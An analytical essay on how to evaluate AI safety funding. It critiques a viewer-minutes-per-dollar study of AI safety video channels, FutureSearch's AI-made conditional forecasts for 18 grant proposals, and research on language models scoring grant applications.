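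Abramovitch wrote a script that collected the view count and length of every video on a channel, and he assumed that people watch 33% of each video. He used creators' own figures when they sent them. He counted unpaid work as a cost, at the market salary the creator named, because the creator could have spent the time on something else.

Abramovitch subtracted income from advertising and sponsors from each channel's costs. The interview podcast Cognitive Revolution cost about $750,000 over two years, including its host's time, and earned $500,000, so he entered a net cost of $250,000, which triples its score. If it had earned $740,000, its score would be 25 times higher still, and at break-even it would be infinite. Abramovitch admitted that the case "somewhat breaks my formulas". He reported that channels earning money were among the most cost-effective, but the subtraction is part of the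 reason. Donations may also do little to help a podcast that already covers its costs.

### Results for ten channels

The table shows the unweighted results as first published. Michael Dickens calculated the views per dollar in the discussion. He also published two scores that combine views and minutes. The second column is calculated from those scores, so most of its figures are accurate to within about 10%.

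| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context (80,000 Hours) | 36 | 360 |
| AI Species (Drew Spartz) | 35 | 350 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 250 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 175 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 140 |
| The Inside View (Michaël Trazzi) | 7 | 60 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 32 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 30 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 20 |
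| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 18 |

After weighting, Abramovitch and Chen estimated that good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar, or 2.5 to 5 hours. They compared this with three ways of buying attention. Paying people the average global income of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy 10 minutes per dollar. Promoting an existing video on YouTube, at 3 cents per view of about 15 seconds, would buy about 8 minutes. A 30-second Super Bowl advert, at $8 million for 120 million viewers, would also buy about 8 minutes, or 24 if its mostly American audience gets a weight of 3.

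The comparison mixes weighted and unweighted minutes. Without weights, the ten channels average about 145 minutes per dollar, 17 times as many as YouTube promotion, but Rational Animations gets only about 3.6 times as many and Doom Debates 2.4 times. The audience weight for the Super Bowl also looks low. Abramovitch wrote in the discussion that weighting by relative income would give the average American a weight of about 7, which would raise the advert to more than 50 QAVM per dollar. However, the advertising figures leave out production costs.

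### Robert Miles's channel, step by step

Sempere's 2021 review gave Miles's LTFF grant its top score largely because of his views. Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for the whole channel, using his script and the 33% assumption. He had found about $300,000 in LTFF grants over three years, but Miles had been making videos for about ten, so he assumed a cost of $100,000 a year, or $1 million in total:

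31.6 million viewer-minutes ÷ $1 million ≈ 32 viewer-minutes per dollar

That puts Miles seventh of the ten. His audience weight was 12, the highest in the study, and his fidelity was 1 by definition. His weights multiplied to 12, so his message weight must also have been 1. The result is about 380 QAVM per dollar, above the range given for good channels.

Miles replied a few days later that he had missed Abramovitch's messages, and he gave very different figures for both minutes and money. The channel's recorded watch time was 46.4 million minutes. He had also appeared in many videos on Computerphile, a computer science channel, and estimated that those about AI added 97.3 million minutes, or 74.8 million without the earliest ones. He didn't think his funding could have reached $1 million, and he got an estimate of about $300,000 from an AI research tool.

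| Inputs | Minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar | QAVM per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study's | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 380 |
| Recorded watch time | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 | 560 |
| The same, counting only grants | 46.4 million | $300,000 | 155 | 1,900 |
| With later Computerphile videos | 121.2 million | $300,000 | 404 | 4,800 |
| With all Computerphile videos on AI | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 | 5,700 |

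The last row is 15 times the first, though both use the same weights, and neither is right. The $300,000 leaves out Miles's unpaid time, which the study counted for everyone, and whatever Computerphile spent on its videos. Another commenter pointed out that Miles had used some of his LTFF money for other projects. With all the Computerphile minutes and the original $1 million, the result is about 1,700 QAVM per dollar. Miles had good reason to separate out his earliest videos, because he made them before he received any funding and they can't be credited to a grant.

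### How much the weights decide

Viewer-minutes per dollar, the measured part of the results, vary 20-fold across the ten channels, while the combined weights vary 120-fold, from 0.1 for Trazzi's TikTok clips to 12 for Miles. Trazzi's YouTube channel, The Inside View, has almost twice as many unweighted minutes per dollar as Miles's, but its weight of 0.2 reduces it to 12 QAVM per dollar, compared with 380 for Miles. Cognitive Revolution, with a weight of about 2.4, has roughly 600 QAVM per dollar.

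Trazzi found his channel's weight of 0.2 hard to understand. His second most watched video was an interview with Miles, and Cognitive Revolution, whose weight was 12 times his, had republished another of his interviews. He proposed a weight of 2.7 for his channel, which would bring it to about 160 QAVM per dollar. Neel Nanda agreed that 0.2 was unreasonable, since most viewers of such a specialised channel are probably already interested in AI safety.

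Abramovitch based Miles's audience weight on a survey of about 50 people. He asked which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch said in the longer discussion thread that he had messaged four people who worked in the field and met the other 46 or so at Mox, a workspace in San Francisco, and at a local social event. Trazzi replied that Miles was bound to come up first because he had been the only well-known AI safety YouTuber for years.

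The survey also shows only that people around the AI safety community have watched Miles, but a funder needs to know how many of Miles's viewers join that community. The three career changes are more useful evidence. At a total cost of $1 million, each one cost about $333,000, at least ten times Holton's range of $12,000 to $30,000 for AI Safety Camp. But Abramovitch found the three among only 50 people, so the true number is probably much higher and the cost per change much lower.

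An average weight also hides the most important viewers. If the president's attention should have a weight of a billion, one minute of it is worth about 2.6 times the weighted total for Miles's whole channel. Chen wanted to include Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast's fans include heads of state. Abramovitch left it out because he thought very few of its episodes counted as AI safety, and nobody in his survey had named Patel. A commenter, Jamie Harris, noted that the formula could have accounted for this with a low weight.

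Replacing Miles as the reference for fidelity would multiply every channel's score by the same number, so the ranking would stay the same, but the comparison with advertising would change. A different baseline for the audience would also change that comparison. Chen thought that using a random human as the baseline might inflate all the scores, and was more confident in the ranking than in the value of one QAVM.

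### Disputed data

Trazzi objected that the study had undercounted his TikTok minutes by a factor of about ten and overstated his costs. He had worked four weeks on a Manifund grant at $2,000 a week, so he put the cost at $8,000 instead of the $24,000 Abramovitch had used. With his figures, his score rose from 18 to 389. The lower cost raised the score by a factor of about three, and the additional minutes raised it by a further factor of about seven.

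Abramovitch defended the cost figure and said it should be $26,000, because Trazzi had been posting clips for 13 weeks. If evaluators ignored unpaid work, creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while. Trazzi accepted the $26,000 and supplied a total of 4.15 million viewer-minutes, which gives 160 per dollar. He had first described the figures of 18 and 389 as quality-adjusted, but both appear to be unweighted. The corrected figure is 16 QAVM per dollar with the study's weight of 0.1 and 160 with Trazzi's weight of 1.0.

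Counting unpaid time is right for judging a project, because it includes everything that went into the clips. Neither cost figure gives the value of Manifund's grant, because Trazzi had already been posting for weeks without it. An evaluator would have to estimate how many clips he would have made anyway.

A larger problem was that Abramovitch and Chen listed 17 million views and a cost of $500,000 for the Future of Life Institute podcast, but the views were for the institute's whole channel. About 12 million of them came from three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Trazzi counted roughly 1 million for the podcast. If the $500,000 was the podcast's budget, the podcast got 2 views per dollar, not 35. Abramovitch confirmed that he had run the script on the whole channel, and said the institute had not answered his questions.

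Abramovitch first estimated the costs of Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, at $3.5 million by adding about 10% for other donors to $3.185 million in known grants. The channel then told him it had spent $4,395,132, about a quarter more. The correction hardly affects its rank, which was eighth both before and after weighting. It had more views than any other channel, but Abramovitch said it had also spent more than all the others combined. For AI Species, he first guessed that viewers watched 50% of each video. Its creator suggested 30% to 35%, then sent the actual data.

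Trazzi thought the assumed 33% watch rate was about three times too high for podcasts, since viewers of his own most popular ones watched about 12%. He also warned that some podcasters buy views through advertising. Abramovitch replied that such spending already counts as a cost. That addresses the problem when minutes are measured, but not when they are estimated from the video's length. For example, if a podcaster buys views of a two-hour episode at 3 cents each, the 33% rate credits each view with 40 minutes, or about 1,300 minutes per dollar. If those viewers leave after 15 seconds, the true figure is about 8 minutes per dollar.

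The ratio of likes to views is a rough check on viewer quality. A commenter on *Videos on the world's most pressing problems by 80,000 Hours* noticed that one of the charity's earlier AI videos, which it had promoted with adverts, had 1.1 million views but only 500 likes (0.05%). The rate for its first AI in Context video was about 4%. Nanda would be "pretty shocked" if adverts reached equally good viewers. Chen agreed that adverts reach less engaged people by default, but thought adverts might suit a funder who mainly wants more people to have heard of AI safety.

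### Whether the hundredth minute is worth as much as the first

The formula counts a viewer's first minute on the subject the same as their hundredth. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour. He argued that long videos convey the most important things first, and that the study's finding against short videos followed from its choice of unit.

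Abramovitch said he might agree with Kaufman in preferring 100 million two-minute views to 4 million hour-long ones, but would choose the hour-long views if there were 5 or 6 million. This implies that an hour-long view is worth 17 to 20 two-minute views, although it contains 30 times as many minutes. Kaufman's preference implies only that it is worth less than 25, so their answers are compatible. On Abramovitch's numbers, the formula overrates an hour-long view by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, which is small compared with the disputes over weights.

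Dickens expected the value of a view to level off much faster as its length increased, and suggested using the logarithm of the minutes. If a view is worth the logarithm of one plus its length in minutes, an hour-long view is worth fewer than four two-minute views, and the formula overrates it eightfold relative to them. If only the number of views counted, Trazzi's TikTok clips would move from last place to first. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted on a video of under a minute. Another commenter, Matt Brooks, thought basically no one acts on a video of any length. He thought short clips were valuable because they introduce the subject to people who have never heard of it and get the platform to show them more.

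Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, proposed using advertisers' prices to measure influence. He estimated that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video than for a view of a long one. A view on his channel lasts about ten minutes, and a view of one of Trazzi's clips lasts about 50 seconds on the corrected figures. Per minute, advertisers therefore pay between about an eighth as much for short clips as for long videos and the same amount. The study's weights value a minute of Trazzi's clips at about a 24th of a minute of Cognitive Revolution. Advertisers' prices suggest that the study's discount for short clips was steep, although advertisers care about sales, and choosing a career isn't much like buying a product.

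### Watching and acting

A reader named lilly compared QAVMs to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out, when what matters is how many cases of malaria the nets prevent. Abramovitch, who used minutes as a proxy for engagement, had already told Kaufman that a funder is really trying to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government.

The proxy can rank videos in the wrong order. Siliconversations, an animation channel not included in the study, published a video urging viewers to write to their political representatives using a tool made by ControlAI, a campaign group. Trazzi says the video led to at least 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. He heard from people at ControlAI that the group's collaboration with Rational Animations had produced far fewer emails, despite 1.4 million views. If it produced fewer than 2,000, its rate was below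 about 0.14%.

Trazzi attributed the difference to the first video being entirely about sending the email. He suggested replacing minutes with the share of viewers who take the action a video promotes. That would be a better measure for a campaign, and tracked links would make it easy to collect. It could be worse for a channel like Miles's, because a career change may take years and several videos. A funder would also still have to guess how many emails it takes to change a politician's vote.

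### Average and marginal cost-effectiveness

Abramovitch and Chen divided each channel's total quality-adjusted viewer-minutes to date by its total cost. They acknowledged that this gives an average, whereas a donor needs the marginal figure, the extra minutes that the next dollar will buy.

AI in Context's published figures show how different the two can be. The channel's result in the study rested on one video, about the AI 2027 scenario. Chana Messinger, who works on the channel, warned at the time that the next video would probably do less well. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) later gave the results for both.

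| | First video | Second video |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | 525 | 144 |

A donor who used the first video to predict the second would have expected more than three and a half times as many minutes per dollar as the second delivered. The second video still delivered about 17 times as many minutes per dollar as YouTube promotion.

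The first video's score also depends on when it is measured. It had about 360 minutes per dollar in September and 525 in December, even though Messinger put its cost at $160,000, more than the $126,000 the study had used. People keep watching a video after its maker has stopped paying for it, so older videos have an advantage. Creators also wanted credit for future growth, but Abramovitch refused because each would have argued that their own channel was about to grow quickly.

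Before the first video came out, the team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. At the video's actual average watch time of 9.4 minutes, that would have been 0.9 to 3 viewer-minutes per dollar, less than paid promotion buys. An evaluator relying on that forecast would have rejected one of the most successful videos in the field. Forecasts that give no weight to rare hits will undervalue this kind of work.

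Averages for established channels err in the opposite direction because they leave out channels that failed. Harris pointed out that anyone judging AI safety videos as a category must count those too. If nine out of ten new channels find no audience and the tenth gets 350 minutes per dollar, a funder who backs all ten equally gets 35 minutes per dollar.

### Manifund's interest in the result

People with a stake in AI safety videos wrote the study. In his introduction to the version in Manifund's newsletter, Chen wrote that videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund might do more video projects, including a fellowship for creators. Mox soon advertised such a fellowship, for 20 emerging creators, as "attention arbitrage" that yields about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. That figure is an average for channels that already had an audience, so it is weak evidence of what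 beginners would achieve.

Chen, who had helped create the QAVM measure, then co-founded the Frame Fellowship, which ran from January to March 2026. According to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, its 11 fellows made more than 260 pieces of content with over 7 million estimated views, and 60% of the fellows received funding or contracts afterwards. The account doesn't give the programme's cost or the minutes watched, which are both needed to calculate its QAVMs per dollar.

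Manifund also tried to evaluate organisations in 2025. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* describes the attempt, which took about 20 hours. The author soon gave up on assessing more than 50 organisations at once, separated work that checks whether AI systems are safe from work that makes them safer, and then looked for nonprofits doing the second kind of work with superintelligent systems in mind. This produced a list of 13, six of which were publicly seeking donations. The author was "pretty unsure" how to rank those six and published no estimate for any of them.

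One obstacle was adverse selection. When a small project asks the public for money, donors may suspect that large funders have already turned it down for a good reason. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* noted that Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus, a research group on the list, some months after Manifund did, but outsiders couldn't tell whether Open Philanthropy had rejected the other groups or never heard from them. It proposed that Manifund let experts comment anonymously, with verdicts such as "Right idea, wrong team", and ask applicants why they had no other funding. Such comments would help donors avoid bad projects but wouldn't provide a numerical evaluation.

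When the video study came out, Abramovitch planned to extend its method to podcasts, books and articles, and eventually to compare them with training programmes, policy work and research.

### Surveys of viewers

A student at Berkeley asked for $14,800 on Manifund to calibrate the QAVM against real viewers. The student planned to hold eight screenings for ten people each, record what they understood and whether they wanted to learn more, and have three raters score about 50 videos for accuracy and depth. No results appear to have been published. Eighty paid viewers at one university would be a poor sample of YouTube's audience, but the screenings could show whether people learn more per minute from Miles's videos than from others, which is what the fidelity weight is meant to measure.

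Messinger reported that 80,000 Hours has no good data on who watches its videos or whether they change anyone's behaviour. She valued an hour of watching at between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour spent reading the charity's website. At her figures of 11 and 39 cents per hour watched, the equivalent of an hour's reading costs $0.33 to $33 for the first video and $1.17 to $117 for the second. She considered even the upper figures good compared with other programmes the charity finds worthwhile. In January 2026 she called the lack of a final measure of impact the team's biggest open question.

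The Existential Risk Observatory informs the public mainly through newspapers and magazines, and has surveyed people about their beliefs. Its founder wrote in the discussion of the study that an average of 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing its material, and that the change persisted. He estimated that it had persuaded 1.8 million people and achieved 254 unweighted minutes per dollar. If the 22% applies to everyone reached, it had 8.2 million readers. At his estimate of about one to two minutes of reading each, it spent 2 to 4 cents per person persuaded, which seems implausibly low. The survey may be sound, but he based the number of readers mostly on circulation figures, which he thought might be too high, and many people who buy a newspaper never read a given article.

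## Forecasting a named outcome at different levels of funding

A donor choosing among open proposals wants to know what another grant would change. Minutes watched and careers started are measures of what earlier money paid for, so they are only indirect evidence of what a new grant would do. A more direct approach is to name an event in advance and estimate its probability with and without the grant.

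Funders have forecast events connected with their grants for years. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates its first recorded probabilities to early 2016, and GiveWell (2024) publishes forecasts on its grant pages. But estimating a grant's effect from a forecast of what will happen after it also requires a forecast of what would happen without it.

In 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts made by AI, forecast both for 18 AI safety proposals. An employee did the work to show donors what the company's product could do, and FutureSearch disclosed this interest when it posted the results. No donor or applicant appears to have commissioned the work. According to FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, the forecasts cost $57 in total, or about $3 per proposal. Sempere's panel had spent $200 to $370 worth of time on each grant.

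### Proposals and outcomes

FutureSearch's research tool and four Claude Code agents searched Manifund, other fundraising pages and grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety funding opportunities. They found about two dozen candidates. FutureSearch kept 18 that it had confirmed were open on July 31, 2026.

Every outcome requires that, by December 31, 2028, an outside party take a costly, publicly documented action that relies on work the project produced after August 1, 2026. FutureSearch chose this kind of uptake because impact is hard to measure, and uptake at least suggests that influential people find the work valuable. It left out projects that didn't fit this format, such as Mox and Doom Debates.

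FutureSearch then wrote a specific version for each proposal, and some are much more demanding than others. AI Digest, which makes public demonstrations of AI, needs three citations, which can come from national news outlets. Forethought, a research group, needs two official policy documents that use its new work as a basis for action. The forecast chance of success without a grant is 47% for AI Digest and 12% for Forethought, and the difference in wording probably explains part of that gap.

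The forecaster gave three probabilities for each proposal, one for each level of funding from the donor: $0, an intermediate amount, and everything the project still needed to reach its goal. Other donors may still give, so a project can receive money even at the $0 level. The intermediate amount isn't the minimum the project needs to go ahead. The forecaster ran an average of 78 searches and read an average of 39 pages per proposal. The table below shows eight of the results, and its last column is the full amount divided by the increase in probability.

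| Proposal | Outcome | Full amount | $0 | Partial | Full | Cost per additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Safety groups or similar adopt 2 of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 20% | 26% | $0.5 million |
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians outside the US sign its statements | $1,000,000 | 39% | 54% | 70% | $3.2 million |
| AI Futures Project | 2 official government settings use its new materials | $456,000 | 43% | 47% | 52% | $5.1 million |
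| PauseAI US | 10 members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 10% | 15% | $5.6 million |
| Tarbell Center | 2 government proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 79% | 81% | $5.7 million |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses or cites its work on verifying AI training | $2,470,000 | 11% | 16% | 27% | $15.4 million |
| Timaeus | 2 outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 47% | 49% | $19.6 million |
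| Forethought | 2 official documents act on its new research | $2,900,000 | 12% | 15% | 21% | $32.2 million |

In its published reasoning, FutureSearch attributes several of these figures to the rules for what counts as a success. The AI Futures Project's best-known reports, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out before August 2026, so a government's use of either one doesn't count. PauseAI US needs all ten signatures on a single letter. The Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, already has a budget of several million dollars and is likely to succeed with or without the grant.

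The Timaeus figures are misleading because its proposal was two years old. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* reports that Timaeus announced in June 2026 that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant about 270 times the $589,000 requested in the Timaeus proposal. The forecaster found the merger and called it the fact about the proposal most relevant to a funding decision, but FutureSearch still listed Timaeus as open. A donor who read only the table would conclude that Timaeus had little use for the money, when it actually no longer existed as a separate organization.

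Early money for the same group may have mattered far more. *Regranting in 2026* treats the $143,000 that Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus in 2023 as if it were a stake in a startup, and calculates that it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million. That number reflects how much Timaeus later raised, not what its research achieved.

### The cost of one additional success

The AI Futures Project shows how the last column works. The full $456,000 raises the probability from 43% to 52%, or 0.09 additional successes on average:

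$456,000 ÷ 0.09 ≈ $5.1 million per additional expected success

If a donor could make many grants like this one, each extra success would cost $5.1 million on average, but spending that amount once would not guarantee a success.

The first $150,000 raises the probability by 4 points, at $3.75 million per additional success, and the remaining $306,000 raises it by 5 points, at $6.1 million. In 17 of the 18 proposals, the partial grant raises the probability more per dollar than the rest of the money does. The exception is AI Safety Camp, where the two rates are equal. A donor who believed these numbers and valued every outcome equally would therefore make mostly partial grants.

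When the estimated effect is small, rounding can greatly change the cost per additional success. For Timaeus, an effect of 3 points gives a cost of $19.6 million. Both published probabilities are whole numbers, so the real effect could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points before rounding, and the cost anywhere from $14.7 million to $29.5 million. The same rounding error would leave the cost for the AI Futures Project between $4.6 million and $5.7 million.

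The forecasts are much less precise than that. FutureSearch gave Claude Code the same information about three proposals and compared its probabilities at $0 of funding with those from FutureSearch's own system. The two were close on Transluce, which makes tools for overseeing AI systems (25% from Claude, 21% from FutureSearch), but not on ControlAI (55% and 39%) or the GPAI Policy Lab (28% and 11%). For the GPAI Policy Lab, the 17-point disagreement is larger than the 16-point forecast effect of giving $2.47 million.

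Each system found things that the other missed. Claude accepted ControlAI's own count of more than 155 British and Canadian supporters, while FutureSearch applied the counting rules and got 120 to 130. Claude found that the GPAI Policy Lab's chief executive sits on the European Union's scientific panel on AI, and that the EU had just begun enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI. Of Claude's figures, FutureSearch published only those for $0, so readers cannot tell whether the two systems agree about what the money would change.

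### Why the effects can't be ranked

FutureSearch sorted its table by the increase in probability, which puts ControlAI first with 31 percentage points, but warned that the order doesn't show which proposals are worthiest. Ranking by cost per additional success would put AI Safety Camp first and Forethought last, at 64 times the cost. That ranking isn't valid either, because it compares different kinds of success, such as another group building on a camp project and a government basing a policy on new research.

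Even for a single project, the effect depends on the threshold the evaluator chooses. Suppose that ControlAI's final signature count follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 90, and that a $1 million grant raises the mean by 72, from 225 to 297. These invented figures reproduce FutureSearch's 39% and 70%.

| Signatures required | Probability at $0 | Probability with $1 million | Effect |
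|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| 250 | 39% | 70% | 31 points |
| 400 | 3% | 13% | 10 points |

With a target of 400, ControlAI would drop from first place to the lower half of the table, although the grant would achieve exactly as much. The Tarbell Center's target may instead understate the effect of its grant. The starting probability was 78%, so no grant could add more than 22 points, and a target of ten citations might have shown a larger effect. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* advises users that two nearly identical forecasts are a real finding that the condition doesn't affect the outcome, but here the forecasts may be close because of the target.

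Forecasting the number of signatures would avoid this problem, and FutureSearch's manual for the tool, *Decision*, explains how. On the invented figures, a signature costs about $14,000. A donor could compare that with the cost of other ways of getting signatures, but would still have to decide what a signature is worth.

FutureSearch leaves donors to judge the value of the outcome. *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (2023) had proposed that grant reviewers predict both the probability and the value of each possible outcome. For a funder who pays $100 million for each basis point of reduction in existential risk, the AI Futures Project's grant breaks even if two official uses of its materials lower the risk by about 0.05 basis points. The forecast doesn't cover whether they would. For a donor who thinks an outcome would be harmful, a large effect is a reason not to give.

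### Asking what the grant would cause

A carelessly worded question about a grant can produce a badly misleading forecast. In an AI policy example from FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude Opus 5 estimated a 62% chance of an AI-caused event with over $1 billion in damages if the United States passed a legislative pause on training the most advanced models by the end of 2026, and an 8% chance if it didn't. The model's reasoning was that Congress was unlikely to pass a pause so soon unless some shock had already happened, and that the same shock could cause the damage, not that the pause itself would cause disasters.

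Grants have a similar problem, because a donor who funds a project has presumably seen signs that it will succeed. FutureSearch tells its forecaster to imagine advising the donor just before the decision, to treat each amount as a separate hypothetical, and to assume other people will react realistically. A public grant might attract other funders, for example, or lead them to give their money elsewhere. The company admits it has no general method for causal forecasting. It relies on having a specific decision-maker who supplies the relevant context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision.

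FutureSearch thinks that grantmaking meets all four almost automatically, but its own exercise had no actual donor, and *Forecast a Decision* confirms that the published run included no facts about one. An anonymous gift and a public grant from a respected foundation could affect other funders quite differently. The sample code in the same guide also assumes that nobody else replaces a grant the donor declines, whereas the published forecasts allow for other funders replacing it. A user who copies the code will therefore estimate a different counterfactual, probably with a lower probability of the outcome at $0 and a larger effect of the grant.

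### What scoring can test

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. FutureSearch reports scoring 0.116 on a benchmark of 2,386 yes-or-no and numerical questions, against 0.120 for Claude Opus 5. It also placed second of 284 entrants in a summer 2026 tournament for forecasting bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website.

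These results are strong, but they come from questions that are easier to test. The benchmark questions resolve within months, and FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* discusses accuracy 30 and 60 days ahead, while the grant outcomes have 29 months to happen. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI forecasters at least as good as the best humans on traditional questions, but puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. FutureSearch plans to add longer horizons and more conditional questions to its benchmark.

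A good Brier score is also very weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate the effect of funding. Suppose 43% and 52% are exactly right for the AI Futures Project. A forecaster who ignored the grant and answered 47.5% in both cases would miss its whole effect, but would score only 0.045² ≈ 0.002 worse on average. That is about half of FutureSearch's narrow lead over Claude Opus 5.

*Forecasting the way I think about it* raises the more basic objection that nobody can score a forecast that holds everything else equal to isolate the effect of one policy, because a world in which only that policy changes never occurs. FutureSearch avoids part of this problem by telling the forecaster not to hold other people's behaviour fixed. Each of the three probabilities is for a world that could occur, and an evaluator can score the one for the world that does, provided the donor's decision is public.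 But nobody can observe the same project both with and without the grant, so no single case can test the 9-point difference.

A funder could test such differences across many cases by choosing at random which good proposals to fund. Some research funders already do this among proposals that pass a quality threshold, according to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026). But to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 43% and 52%, a funder would need about 480 funded and 480 unfunded proposals. The LTFF made only about 820 grants in its lifetime.

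FutureSearch doesn't appear to have reported any outcome as resolved by early December 2026. Successes may come early, but most failures won't be certain until the deadline, so a count of resolved cases before then will make the projects look too successful. The forecasts at $0 already allow for whatever other donors may give. If they are right, about six of the 18 outcomes should happen by the end of 2028. Comparing the actual number with six would be a rough test of the starting probabilities. It would be weaker than a test on 18 independent cases, because the forecaster lowered many of its estimates on the same assumption, that governments and AI companies rarely give formal credit to outside work.

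### Information and benefits outside the forecast

The forecaster read public web pages and didn't contact applicants. The pages were sometimes enough to correct a proposal. Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, had no funding listed on grantmaking.ai, but FutureSearch found that he had already raised about $52,000 on Manifund. It couldn't have found a pending application to another funder or an employee's unannounced plan to leave. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes planned profiles that applicants can update with how long their money will last and where else they have applied, which would supply some of this missing information.

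FutureSearch also warned that red flags get too little attention if they barely change the probability. For example, evidence that a campaign group had mistreated its staff might hardly affect how many politicians sign its statement, but many donors would want to know about it.

Good results can also be irrelevant to the forecast. Nine signatures in Congress would not count, nor would anything that happens in 2029. AI Safety Camp mainly produces new researchers, and at Holton's figure of $12,000 to $30,000 each, its $50,000 request would pay for roughly two to four. None of them would count unless an outside group adopted the camp's outputs.

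FutureSearch had supplied forecasts for AI 2027, which was published by the AI Futures Project, one of the organisations it assessed. There is no sign of favouritism in the result, since only three of the 18 proposals have a smaller effect than the Project's. A bigger concern is that FutureSearch sells forecasts, and it both chose the outcomes and ran the comparison between its own product and Claude. However, it published the evidence that Claude found and its product missed.

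### Language models as grant reviewers

Others have used language models to score proposals without forecasting an event. In June 2025, Manifund's *Announcing Manival* introduced a tool that searches the web for evidence on criteria chosen by the donor, such as the team's expertise, and uses Claude Opus to combine the results into an overall evaluation. The tool can also simulate how a particular grantmaker might judge a project. Manifund expected it to be most useful for finding promising projects to investigate, and didn't want people to defer to it.

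One commenter tried Manival on an applicant they knew and was surprised by the low score. The tool had deducted points for missing information about the team, although the application contained plenty. The commenter also asked how Manival would handle adverse selection. The reply was that donors could add their own criterion, such as whether Open Philanthropy had funded a project before and then declined to fund it again. It added that adverse selection probably wastes little money compared with the potential gains from growing the field. The commenter agreed that other problems were larger but still advised anyone giving six figures or more to check with professional grantmakers. This advice seems right, because a web search can't find rejections that funders keep private.

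The evidence is better on how models score applications to ordinary research funders. Thelwall and colleagues had six models score 2,267 British applications. The best, Gemma 3 27B, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Its correlation with a single reviewer was 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between two reviewers. Its correlation with a member of the final panels was only 0.14, far below the 0.38 between two members. The study used only small and medium-sized models that could run offline and gave them only two sections of each application, so the best models of late 2026 might do considerably better with the full text.

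*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested which planted flaws language models would catch in six research proposals. The models did best when they reviewed one section at a time, but every system missed most flaws in clarity. Simulating a panel of experts cost more and worked no better than a single reading. The feedback was mostly valid but focused more on checking compliance than on judging the proposal as a whole.

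Showing people a model's review can also change their own. Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a system that breaks a foundation's criteria into 228 small checks and drafts a review for a person to correct. On 35 applications, its agreement with reviewers who had never seen the drafts was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When reviewers read the drafts first, agreement was 0.58. Some of the difference may arise because the first figure is for whole applications and the second is for individual criteria. But the reviewers may also have shifted their judgments towards the drafts, as Sempere's panel may have done with his briefing.
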